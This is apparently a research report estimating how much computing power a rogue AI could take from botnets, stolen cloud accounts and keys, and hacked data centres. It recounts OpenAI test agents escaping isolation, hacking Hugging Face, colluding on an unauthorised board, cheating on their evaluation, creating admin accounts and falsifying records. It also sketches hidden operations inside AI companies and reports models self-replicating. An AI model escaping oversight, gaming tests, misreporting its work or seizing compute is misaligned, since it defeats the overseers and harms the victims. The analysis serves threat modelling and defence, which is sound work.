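The formula also leaves out the AI accelerators in many recent laptops. Microsoft requires the accelerators in computers it markets as Copilot+ PCs to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second, or about 0.02 H100e each. If one in ten of the 10 million infected computers had such an accelerator, also available 30% of the time, these accelerators would add 6,000 H100e to the 15,000. This amount will probably grow as people replace older laptops. Ordinary processors would also add some compute, though they are slow at this kind of work.

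None of these figures allows for limited memory or slow home internet connections, which would reduce the useful AI work the machines could do together.

### What volunteers have supplied

Folding@home offers a way to check the estimate, because people volunteer their home computers to the project so that researchers can simulate how proteins move. The volunteers knew what they were running and could leave their machines on for it, so their contribution indicates what home computers can supply when the owners cooperate.

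Folding@home reached its peak in 2020, when it was studying the virus that causes Covid-19. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* describes the work. "Exascale" means at least a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) operations per second. At 1,979 trillion operations per second for each H100, that is about 500 H100e. This figure understates Folding@home's capacity because its simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, which take more work to process than the 8-bit numbers in the H100e measure.

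An RTX 4060 can perform about eight times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones. If the volunteers' computers had the same ratio, a billion billion 32-bit operations per second would equal about 4,000 H100e. The real ratio is uncertain because many of their graphics cards were older and some of the work ran on ordinary processors.

Another approach is to compare 32-bit performance. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so Folding@home would have equalled about 15,000 H100s for that kind of work. The match with the botnet illustration is a coincidence. The figure overstates what the volunteers' machines could have done for AI, because the H100's main strength is the less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

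The 4,000 figure, the most useful for this comparison, suggests that an estimate in the low thousands is realistic for a large network of home computers. An estimate of 15,000 is high but not absurd, especially since graphics cards have improved since 2020. But Folding@home's volunteers were interested in science and often in computers, and they probably owned better hardware than the typical botnet victim. The project also divides its simulations into pieces that run independently, which suits scattered home computers much better than training a large AI model does.

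### How botnets end

Some botnets last for years. Sality lasted 23 years, although it had shrunk to a small fraction of its peak by the end, and 911 S5 ran for about eight. Kimwolf appeared in October 2025, and the authorities moved against it five months later, in March 2026. A botnet that maintained 15,000 H100e for five months would supply about 55 million H100e-hours. Kimwolf attracted attention partly because of its record-breaking attacks, so a rogue AI that used infected computers quietly might keep them for longer.

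Authorities usually stop a botnet by seizing the servers and domains that its operator uses to send commands. 911 S5 shut down in July 2022 after a data breach, but its alleged operator later tried to rebuild it under another name. In May 2024 authorities arrested him and seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers. The warrants against Aisuru, Kimwolf and the other two botnets in March 2026 also covered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Seizures like these cut infected machines off from their operator but generally leave the malware in place.

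Police can also arrest a botnet's operator. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Canadian police had arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of running the Kimwolf botnet. If a rogue AI ran the botnet, there would be nobody to arrest, and the authorities would have to find every copy of the AI that could command it.

Suppliers can sometimes do more than the police. Synthient's research in January 2026 led dozens of companies whose networks Kimwolf had exploited to fix the weakness, which helped break the botnet into smaller pieces. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported that other botnets had copied Kimwolf and were competing for the same devices. Google updated Android's built-in protection to block BadBox 2.0 automatically, but most infected devices ran versions of Android without it. In the case of XCPE, the manufacturer itself had installed the malware. Google stopped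 working with the company and closed the gap that had let it do so.

Governments have also removed malware directly from other people's machines, with a court's permission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that investigators cleaned more than 100 servers in November 2026. These servers helped spread the malware, which had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so the operation did not clean most of the victims' computers. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, worked with internet providers to find the remaining infected systems and notify their owners.

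Earlier operations reached many more machines. In August 2023, the FBI took control of the QakBot botnet, identified more than 700,000 infected computers and sent them a program that removed the malware, though the number cleaned may have been lower. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, after French investigators found a way to make it delete itself.

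The permission in these cases was narrow. In the QakBot operation, investigators could remove what the criminals had installed, but they did not remove other malware or read the owners' files. They could do this on a large scale because they had gained control of the botnet's servers and could send commands to the infected computers. A rogue AI that protected its command system well might prevent investigators from taking control this way.

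The cases show that the law sometimes lets defenders change software on a private computer without asking its owner. But in all three, criminals had already infected the machines. Christiano's worst case, in which aligned AI gets to vulnerable computers first, would require permission to enter machines that nobody had yet attacked, which these court orders did not grant.

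## What stolen cloud accounts and model access keys could supply

Thieves can get data-centre computing power by using a paying customer's account. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 1,400 H100s for the day. In most documented cases, though, the thieves gained the use of a language model, which would not let a rogue AI run copies of itself.

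### Renting chips and buying answers

A cloud account lets its holder rent computers, including servers with AI chips. Whoever controls the account can run any software on them, including copies of a rogue AI. The cloud company can see how many chips the account is using but usually not what they are calculating.

A model access key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider runs its own model on its own chips, returns an answer and bills the owner of the key. A thief cannot load other weights onto those chips, and the provider can monitor the requests and refuse them.

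A stolen key would therefore give a rogue AI a capable assistant. The main exception is a rogue AI that is itself a copy of a model sold to the public. The key would then let it use the same weights, but under the provider's filters and monitoring.

A stolen cloud account can supply access to both language models and graphics chips. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used a company's cloud account to switch on language models the company had never activated. Muncaster adds that thieves also use such accounts to rent graphics chips.

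Google suspects that one hacking group linked to China broke into cloud accounts to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that this hid the group's activity from model providers. This closely parallels a rogue AI running itself on stolen accounts. Good figures for stolen chip rental are scarce, so any estimate has to rely mainly on figures for stolen model access.

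### Documented thefts

Researchers published the first documented cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024, according to the cloud security company Sysdig. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that a thief using the most expensive models could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Real charges have since reached that level in Mandiant's cases.

One of the best-described thefts was from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and used it for about three weeks. The key gave access only to publicly available models. The attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, but METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

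METR eventually realised that the extra use was not part of its own testing, revoked the key and told the developer. In May it faced a second campaign, by attackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced models. It found no sign that they obtained anything private.

A thief can also run up a large bill with a small customer's key. A three-person company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, someone used its stolen key to incur $82,314 in charges in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Google had not reduced the bill by early March.

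The largest bills for stolen model access in 2026 were around $1 million. Mandiant found that some organisations had been charged that much before anyone revoked the thief's access. Sugue reports that one reseller shifted almost $1 million of costs to a victim while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also dealt with thefts that led to nearly $1 million in charges.

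Older frauds involving rented computers were larger. In 2019 US prosecutors charged a Singaporean man, Ho Jun Jia, with using stolen identities to obtain more than $5 million of cloud computing, which they said he used to mine cryptocurrency between October 2017 and February 2018. Cloud companies have had years to improve their checks since, but the case shows that one person could once keep a large fraud going for months.

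People kept the proceeds in all these cases. In the summer of 2026, Symantec, another security company, found an agent that was closer to a rogue AI and used hijacked language models to plan its own attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including looking for more victims, stealing credentials and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

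The agent still had human operators, who sent its instructions to a decoy that Symantec had built to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the agent's tools. The figure of 100,000 actions is therefore a limit in the agent's design, and the agent may never have come close to it.

Attempts at this kind of theft are common. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs looking for models to use or trying stolen keys. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 attack sessions on a different set of decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. These counts measure interest in stolen models but reveal little about how much compute thieves obtain from real models.

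### From dollars to chips

The conversion from money to compute is:

H100e = value of the stolen use ÷ price per H100e-hour ÷ hours of use

The $3 price is an assumption, set above the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024 because prices have since risen and customers who rent a few chips at short notice generally pay more than those with large contracts. At $3, the METR theft comes to 200,000 H100e-hours, or about 400 H100s running for three weeks. Over the same period, it would be about 600 H100s at $2 and 200 at $6.

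| Case | Value | Duration | Equivalent at $3 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key, 2026 | About $600,000 | About 3 weeks | 400 |
| Mexican company's key, 2026 | $82,314 | About 2 days | 570 |
| Highest daily charges in Mandiant's cases, 2026 | Over $100,000 | 1 day | Over 1,400 |
| Ho's alleged fraud, 2017–2018 | Over $5 million | 4 to 5 months | About 500 |

The last row shows what the same money would rent today, since the H100 did not exist in 2017.

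A bill for model access gives only a rough estimate of the computing power used, because the provider's price also covers staff, research and profit. If chips account for half the price, the thieves in the METR case were using about 200 H100s. Providers also charge different rates for different models, and usually charge more for output text than for input text, so equal bills can represent quite different amounts of computation.

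The number of requests is no better a guide. In one Mandiant case, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Unit 42 says illicit resellers can generate tens of millions of requests a day, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which implies a price of about one cent per request. At that price, the 500,000 requests would cost around $5,000, equivalent to about 200 H100s for eight hours.

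These figures probably overstate the amount of hardware involved, but they may understate its usefulness. A provider keeps its chips busy by combining requests from many customers, so a thief who rented the same chips would probably get less text out of them. The provider's model may also be better than any the thief could run.

### What limits a theft

Cloud companies usually limit how many of the most sought-after chips an account can rent, and new accounts often start with a limit of zero. So a thief gains most from an account whose owner already rents a lot of them. But Unit 42 found that many model providers set no limit on how much text an account can buy and bill for it later, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict.

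A spending cap of $1,800, ten times the Mexican company's normal monthly spending, would have stopped the theft after little more than an hour, because the bill grew by about $1,700 an hour on average. But a cap has to leave room for legitimate use, so the accounts with the highest caps belong to customers with large and irregular needs, and these accounts are the most useful to steal. A cap also gives less protection if the stolen account has permission to change it.

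At the time, METR could not set a cap on that kind of key. It also missed the warning signs because its researchers regularly ran very large tests and were used to error messages about excessive use, many of which were spurious. METR was not paying for the credits, so it received no surprising bill. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

Providers sometimes notice a theft before the victim does. In October 2026, an intruder took 29 keys from Comet, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. An AI provider spotted unusual activity and alerted Comet, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). The intruder had been in Comet's test workspaces for about two days, compared with three weeks in METR's case.

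Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts under false names, as prosecutors say Ho did. They do much less to prevent the theft of an existing account, since its real owner has already passed them. Thieves also avoid bans, as Markovic notes, because the provider would ban the victim's account. A provider could ask for identification again when someone suddenly requests much more than an account normally uses, but this would annoy honest customers who are growing fast.

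The chip shortage also limits what a thief could get from a stolen account, which can be used to rent only the chips the cloud company has free. In 2026 most AI chips were busy, and someone who wanted 10,000 connected H100s at short notice would have had trouble finding them even with unlimited money. A thief using a model provider's service also competes with paying customers, and a theft big enough to slow the service would attract attention.

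Once a provider learns that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key everywhere almost immediately, whereas infected home computers are much harder to recover. How long a thief can use a stolen account therefore depends almost entirely on how long the theft goes unnoticed.

Revocation also matters to the pre-emption objection. A defender may need a court order to repair a stranger's computer, but a provider can cancel keys to its own service without breaking into anything. Aligned AI that monitored accounts for a provider could cut off this source of compute with only the provider's permission. However, Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover what they are charged, so a provider may not bear the full cost of failing to detect a theft, which would weaken its incentive to look for one.

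### How far many thefts could add up

An attack on the hosting company Railway suggests how much a large number of stolen keys is worth. Railway runs software for other developers, many of whom store their model access keys with it. In October 2026 attackers had access to its systems for about 26 hours and took some of these keys. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent...* (2026) reports that thieves used the keys to run up about $740,000 in charges, and that the attack may have exposed the data of up to 100,000 customer workspaces.

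That averages $7.40 per workspace, although 100,000 workspaces is an upper limit and the real number may be much lower. METR's single key yielded almost as much as the whole Railway attack, so the number of keys a thief collects matters less than whether a few of them belong to heavy users.

Railway suspects that the attackers sold the keys, so the buyers may have kept using them after the break-in ended. Spending the $740,000 within the same 26 hours would have taken the equivalent of about 9,500 H100s, while spending it over a week would have taken about 1,500. Railway asked the AI providers to refund its customers and promised to cover anything they didn't refund. Zeabur, a similar company in Taiwan, had also promised compensation after thieves used its customers' keys, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026).

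A criminal group's AI agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News. Google's report on the case covers credentials in general, and many may have had nothing to do with AI. If there were 5,000 and each was worth $7.40, as in the Railway attack, they would supply only about 25 H100s for three weeks. If one in a hundred was as valuable as METR's key, they would supply 20,000 H100s for the same period.

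Multiplying the worst case by the number of available keys gives an absurd total. *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online. If thieves had used every one as heavily as the Mexican company's, they would have needed about 1.6 million H100e for two days, roughly a third of all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, and run up $236 million in charges. Google could not have supplied that much without taking chips away from other customers, and it would surely have noticed.

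A better estimate takes account of the fact that old thefts end as new ones begin:

H100e held at once = new thefts per day × H100e per theft × days until revocation

If a rogue AI carried out one new theft a day, each the size of METR's and lasting three weeks, it would hold about 8,400 H100e at any time. Ten thefts a day would give it 84,000. If providers and customers noticed each theft within two days, ten a day would give it only 8,000.

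The known thefts of 2026 were far smaller in total. The METR, Mexican and Railway cases and two bills of $1 million add up to about $3.4 million, enough to run around 130 H100s for a year. Many victims probably don't disclose thefts publicly. If the true total were a hundred times as large, it would come to about $940,000 a day, enough to run 13,000 H100s. A few of the resellers described by Unit 42 could account for that much if all the access they sold was stolen.

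A rogue AI might get more compute this way than criminals have, because it could use everything it stole instead of finding customers for it, and it might find valuable accounts faster. A reasonable middle estimate is that it could hold about 10,000 H100e at one time, with a low estimate of a few hundred and a high estimate of 100,000. Ten million infected home computers might supply a similar amount, 15,000 H100e, but much of the compute from stolen accounts and keys would come as use of other companies' models.

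Holding 100,000 H100e with stolen credentials would run up about $7 million in fraudulent charges every day. A few companies sell most of the world's cloud computing and access to leading models, so they could coordinate a response to losses on that scale. They could put low spending caps on every account, or cancel all existing keys and make customers apply for new ones. Cancelling the keys would stop many legitimate services from working until their owners replaced them, so providers might wait longer than they should.

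## What compromised data centres and computing clusters could supply

A computing cluster is a group of machines joined by fast links so that they can work on one problem. Breaking into one can yield far more compute than infecting a home computer. A single server with eight H100s supplies about as much compute as 5,300 of the infected computers in the earlier botnet illustration, and a large cluster has hundreds of such servers. An intruder who controlled these servers could also run any model, which a stolen model key does not allow.

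The delay between machines also matters. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives a delay of 0.7 microseconds for a research supercomputer of 2020. The delay over home internet connections might be 20 milliseconds, nearly 30,000 times as long.

To use a cluster's chips, an intruder needs control of either the machines or the scheduling software that normally decides whose programs run on them. An intruder who reaches only the stored files can copy data, perhaps including a model's weights, but cannot run programs. News reports often call both kinds of break-in a compromise.

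### Research supercomputers and Ray clusters

In May 2020, intruders got into supercomputers at research centres across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists nearly a dozen affected supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The German organisation bwHPC reported an incident affecting five university machines, according to ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*. SecurityWeek also named systems at the Jülich and Leibniz supercomputing centres, two of the largest in Germany.

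It is unclear how much computing the intruders did. INCIBE says they mined Monero, a cryptocurrency. EGI (2020), a federation of European research data centres, reported mining software in only some of the cases. The University of Edinburgh denied that the incident on ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, involved mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, thought the mining might well be camouflage.

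Even full control of these machines would have supplied little AI compute. ARCHER, Jülich's JUWELS and Leibniz's SuperMUC had about 540,000 processor cores in total. At 500 billion 8-bit operations per second per core, a generous estimate for processors of that time, they amount to about 140 H100e, excluding any graphics chips. The same kind of break-in would matter much more today, because Jülich's newer machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100.

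Bath's supercomputer, Balena, was small, with 3,000 cores and 400 users. The intruders probably had access to it for about ten days, and the university treated 3 May as the start of the attack. Late on 11 May, Bath's staff received an email about problems at ARCHER. On the afternoon of 13 May, the system administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena, and 47 minutes later told its users that it was offline. Bath's staff started looking because of the trouble elsewhere, apparently not because anyone had noticed a loss of computing power.

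Criminals have also used clusters built for AI. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines, and some owners leave their Ray clusters open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting such clusters for about seven months, and had compromised hundreds and used some to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign.

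If the attackers had 300 clusters with eight Nvidia A100s each, they controlled about 750 H100e, since an A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing power. Eight chips per cluster is a guess, and many clusters probably had fewer or none. But the case shows that hijackers can keep using AI hardware for months when its owners have left it unprotected.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into clusters without any person directing them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off, and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

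Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would score them so that they could cheat on it. They were not trying to accumulate compute.

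The agents nevertheless gained control of machines as well as data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and gained full control of at least one production machine. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator access to several clusters, and they started their own programs on two of those clusters. They also took credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

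The agents also used accounts at other companies. OpenAI (2026) counted four, each on a different service. The agents relayed traffic and staged files through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. At Modal, a cloud computing company, they took over a customer's application and used it as a base for the attack, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact.

The agents seem to have gained almost no compute from this. OpenAI's report mentions no AI chips among what they took. If each of the 41 servers had 48 processor cores, each able to perform 500 billion operations per second, the servers together would equal about half of one H100. With administrator access to clusters, the agents might have obtained more if they had sought it.

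The agents diverted some of OpenAI's own compute. OpenAI had assigned chips to separate tests, and the agents pooled the work of those tests for their own projects, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Even if each of the 1,200 agents had used a whole H100, which is probably an overestimate because one chip can serve several agents, together they would have used 0.07% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

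Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It made the incident public on 16 July, three days after the main activity ended. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

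OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. By then some agents had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The company stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. On 25 July it halted all training and inference of the model that had driven the attack. The agents had never moved to chips outside OpenAI's reach, so the company could shut them down.

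OpenAI had missed earlier chances to do so. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated unusual network activity and decided the test could continue. In early July they took the affected system offline and repaired it, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

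Hugging Face's defenders also met an obstacle like the one in the pre-emption objection, because rules limited how they could use other companies' AI. They first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The defenders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own compute, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

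### From entering a cluster to keeping it

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, no defenders responded, and the models started with more access than the institute had intended. They only had to obtain one administrator's credential, and did not have to keep control afterwards. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Even the faster model typically needed about 15 hours. A hyperscaler has security staff who could intervene in that time, and customers who would complain if their programs stopped.

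Security staff do not always respond to an intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) staged attacks on two organisations at their request, and its testers got into both. At one, a water organisation, defenders isolated the first three computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). At the other, a government organisation, the security team received alerts but did not act on them, partly because thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. Neither was a data-centre company, but the difference suggests that how long an intruder can stay depends heavily on the owner.

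Using hijacked chips for AI also leaves physical signs. Based on the data-centre capacity OpenAI disclosed, an H100 and its share of the server need roughly 1.5 kilowatts. If a rogue AI put 10,000 idle H100s to work, the site's power use could rise by up to 15 megawatts. The owner could see this on its power meters even if the AI had falsified the software's usage records.

Most AI chips were busy in 2026, so a rogue AI would usually have to take over chips already in use. Power use might hardly change, but the programs running on those chips would slow down or stop.

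Owners could more easily overlook a small theft. Chips fail and programs crash in any large data centre, so losing 3,000 H100e at a site like Colossus 1, about 1% of its capacity, might look like ordinary faults. At $3 per H100e-hour, that loss would cost about $216,000 a day, which gives the owner good reason to investigate. But if nobody found the cause for 200 days, the rogue AI would get 14.4 million H100e-hours, as much as it would get from holding the entire site for two days.

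Once owners discover an intruder, they can disconnect the site from the internet or turn off its power, which a program running on the chips cannot restore by itself. Staff at the University of Bath took its Balena cluster offline remotely because the pandemic had left no IT staff on campus.

Bringing a machine back safely can take much longer. Balena stayed offline for nine days while staff tried to rebuild it and work out how the intruders had gained control. They restarted it with updated software, without knowing whether the update had fixed the flaw. Nine days without Colossus 1 would cost nearly $200 million at $3 per H100e-hour, so the owner of a large site might wait for stronger evidence before shutting it down, or isolate only part of it.

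These defences are weakest if the rogue AI is already inside an AI company. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, imagines agents maintaining a hidden operation on their developer's compute. They could interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as the company built them. The company would keep paying for the chips and power because it would believe the chips were doing its own work. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

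The July incident lends this some support. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though only on a small scale. A hidden operation that used 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 17,000 H100e, slightly more than the illustrative botnet of 10 million home computers. If it used much more, it would delay the company's research or its service to customers, and staff would be more likely to notice. Unlike a botnet, it would also depend on one company, which could turn everything off once it found out.

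The formula used for stolen accounts also applies to clusters that a rogue AI breaks into from outside. If the AI took one new cluster of 1,000 H100e every day and kept each for ten days, about as long as the intruders had access to Balena, it would hold 10,000 H100e at a time. If owners removed it within two days, it would hold no more than 2,000. A middle estimate of 10,000 H100e is reasonable but assumes far more success with large clusters than any known attacker has had. The Ray attacks suggest a low estimate of several hundred.

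### When one flaw opens many sites

A rogue AI could exceed these figures by breaking into many clusters at once. Data centres often run the same operating systems and management software, so a flaw in one product can expose all the sites that use it.

The OpenAI agents found several such flaws. They broke out of their test environment through Artifactory, a product that companies use to store and distribute software. Its maker, JFrog, credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had reported them to JFrog so that other customers could get a fix, whereas a rogue AI would have kept them secret. The agents also took over one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw in Linux, the operating system that most data centres use.

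Owners cannot always install security updates quickly. Programs on Balena, Bath's cluster, could run for up to a week, so clearing the machine for an update could take a week or more, and staff updated it only about once a year. AI companies have a similar reason to delay, since an update may interrupt a long training run. Even prompt updates would not have protected Bath if, as Davenport believes, the intruders used a flaw that nobody else knew about.

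The 86 large sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an average of about 160,000 H100e each. If a rogue AI used one flaw to take over ten average sites, and their owners took two days to remove it, it would have 1.6 million H100e for that time, or about 77 million H100e-hours. The illustrative botnet would take more than five months to supply as much. This total is a reasonable high estimate for clusters, but the AI would have to do a great deal in those two days to benefit from it.

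A rogue AI probably could not compromise all the sites in the same way. The hyperscalers design much of their own hardware and software, and a flaw that lets an intruder into an office network or a software store may not give control of the chips. Using ten sites at full power would also alert many owners and customers at once. But specialists who can remove intruders are scarce, and owners would find it harder to shut down ten sites than one if hospitals, banks or governments depended on them.

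When one site discovers a break-in, its owner can help protect other sites by warning them quickly. Warnings spread poorly in 2020. Jülich's warning reached ARCHER only through the German and British offices of Cray, the supercomputer maker, and some British centres did not share what they knew. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute today, so each has fewer other owners to warn, but it would have to tell competitors about a break-in before fully understanding it.

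## How much useful AI work hijacked machines can do

A large AI model needs fast links between chips and enough memory to hold its weights, but the H100e totals don't measure either. Infected home computers are short of both, so 1,000 H100e spread across them can do far less AI work than 1,000 H100e in one data centre.

### Running a large model on home computers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To do this at a useful speed, the chips must keep the model's weights in their own fast memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, also called parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

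1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

The RTX 4090, one of the best home graphics cards, has 24 GB of memory, so it would take at least 21 of them to hold the model's weights. The more common RTX 4060 has 8 GB, so it would take 63.

Each card would hold a few of the model's layers, which are the successive steps of its calculation. For each token, the first computer would do its part and send the result to the second, and so on through all 21, before the model could start on the next token. If each transfer over home internet took 20 milliseconds, a token would take 420 milliseconds and a 1,000-token answer would take seven minutes. That is about 2.4 tokens a second, whereas Epoch AI assumes users expect at least 35. Providers often have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which can roughly triple the speed, but that would still give the group only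 about 7 tokens a second.

The group could work on many conversations at once, like an assembly line, but upload speeds would then limit it. A model of this size requires sending roughly 14 kilobytes per token at each transfer. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, a computer could send about 540 tokens a second. Most of these would be input, which the model has to read before answering. In Epoch AI's standard example, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the whole group would produce only about 60 output tokens a second.

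Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running the same model produces about 400,000. The rack has about 180 H100e and the home computers about 7, so the rack produces about 270 times as much text per H100e. Compressing the data and saving the results of earlier reading would narrow the gap, perhaps to a factor of 30 to 100.

Memory is tight as well. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and Kimi's take about 280 MB per 8,000 tokens. With the weights loaded, 21 cards would have a combined 4 GB left, enough for 14 conversations of that length but not for a single agent task with 128,000 tokens of context. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long agent conversations strain chip memory, and that data centres running them have to move stored results quickly between machines.

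Owners would also keep switching their computers off. If each computer stayed on for three hours on average, a group of 21 would lose one about every nine minutes. A replacement would take almost an hour to download its 24 GB share of the weights from another home computer. A rogue AI would therefore have to keep many spare computers with the weights already loaded, and these would do no useful work until they were needed.

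A single data-centre server with eight H100s avoids nearly all of this. It has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights and either about 500 short conversations or 30 long ones. The links between its chips carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, tens of thousands of times as much as a home upload connection.

### Small models need much less

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits each, so it fits on one 24 GB graphics card with room for a fairly long conversation. A computer with such a card can run the model alone and needs the internet only to receive tasks and report results. Home cards compare quite well with data-centre chips for a model this small, since an RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's memory speed and arithmetic speed.

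A small model can also be capable enough to spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models could set up working copies on other machines when told to. The conditions were easy, as each target had one deliberately simple flaw, no defences and a suitable AI chip.

| Model | Copies that worked | Hardware per copy |
|---|---|---|
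| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | One A100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | One A100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | Two H100s |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were installing the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Copies of that Qwen model sometimes made further copies, with success rates of 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

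The rates would be lower against defended machines, and higher for the stronger models released since. The hardware column is more useful here. About 3,000 A100s make up 1,000 H100e, and they could hold 3,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model. The same amount in H100 servers could hold 125 copies of Kimi. (Each copy can handle several conversations at once, so the number of separate agents would be larger in both cases.)

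Estimates for lawful compute also vary widely. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones.

A rogue AI that began as a trillion-parameter model could use home computers to run smaller models as assistants, but it would need better hardware to run more copies of itself. It could try to train a small model to imitate its behaviour, though the small model would probably be less capable.

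This limit is likely to weaken with time. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to catch up quickly with today's leading models. A home graphics card bought in 2024 could therefore run a much more capable model in 2028, even though its H100e rating would not change.

### A measure that includes memory and links

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by operations per second. Epoch created the index because newer chips often improve inference much more than they improve arithmetic speed.

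In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e in the world's stock could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

Buyers of the latest data-centre hardware got most of that improvement. In a GB200 rack, 72 chips share 13.4 terabytes of memory and can read it at 576 terabytes a second, fast enough to go through all of Kimi's weights in under a millisecond. Home computers have gained nothing comparable, since their owners buy graphics cards one at a time and connect them through ordinary internet providers. The H100e totals therefore understate the advantage of lawful data centres over botnets, and by a growing amount. This does not apply to hijacked data-centre chips, because an intruder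 who controls a GB200 rack also gets its memory and links.

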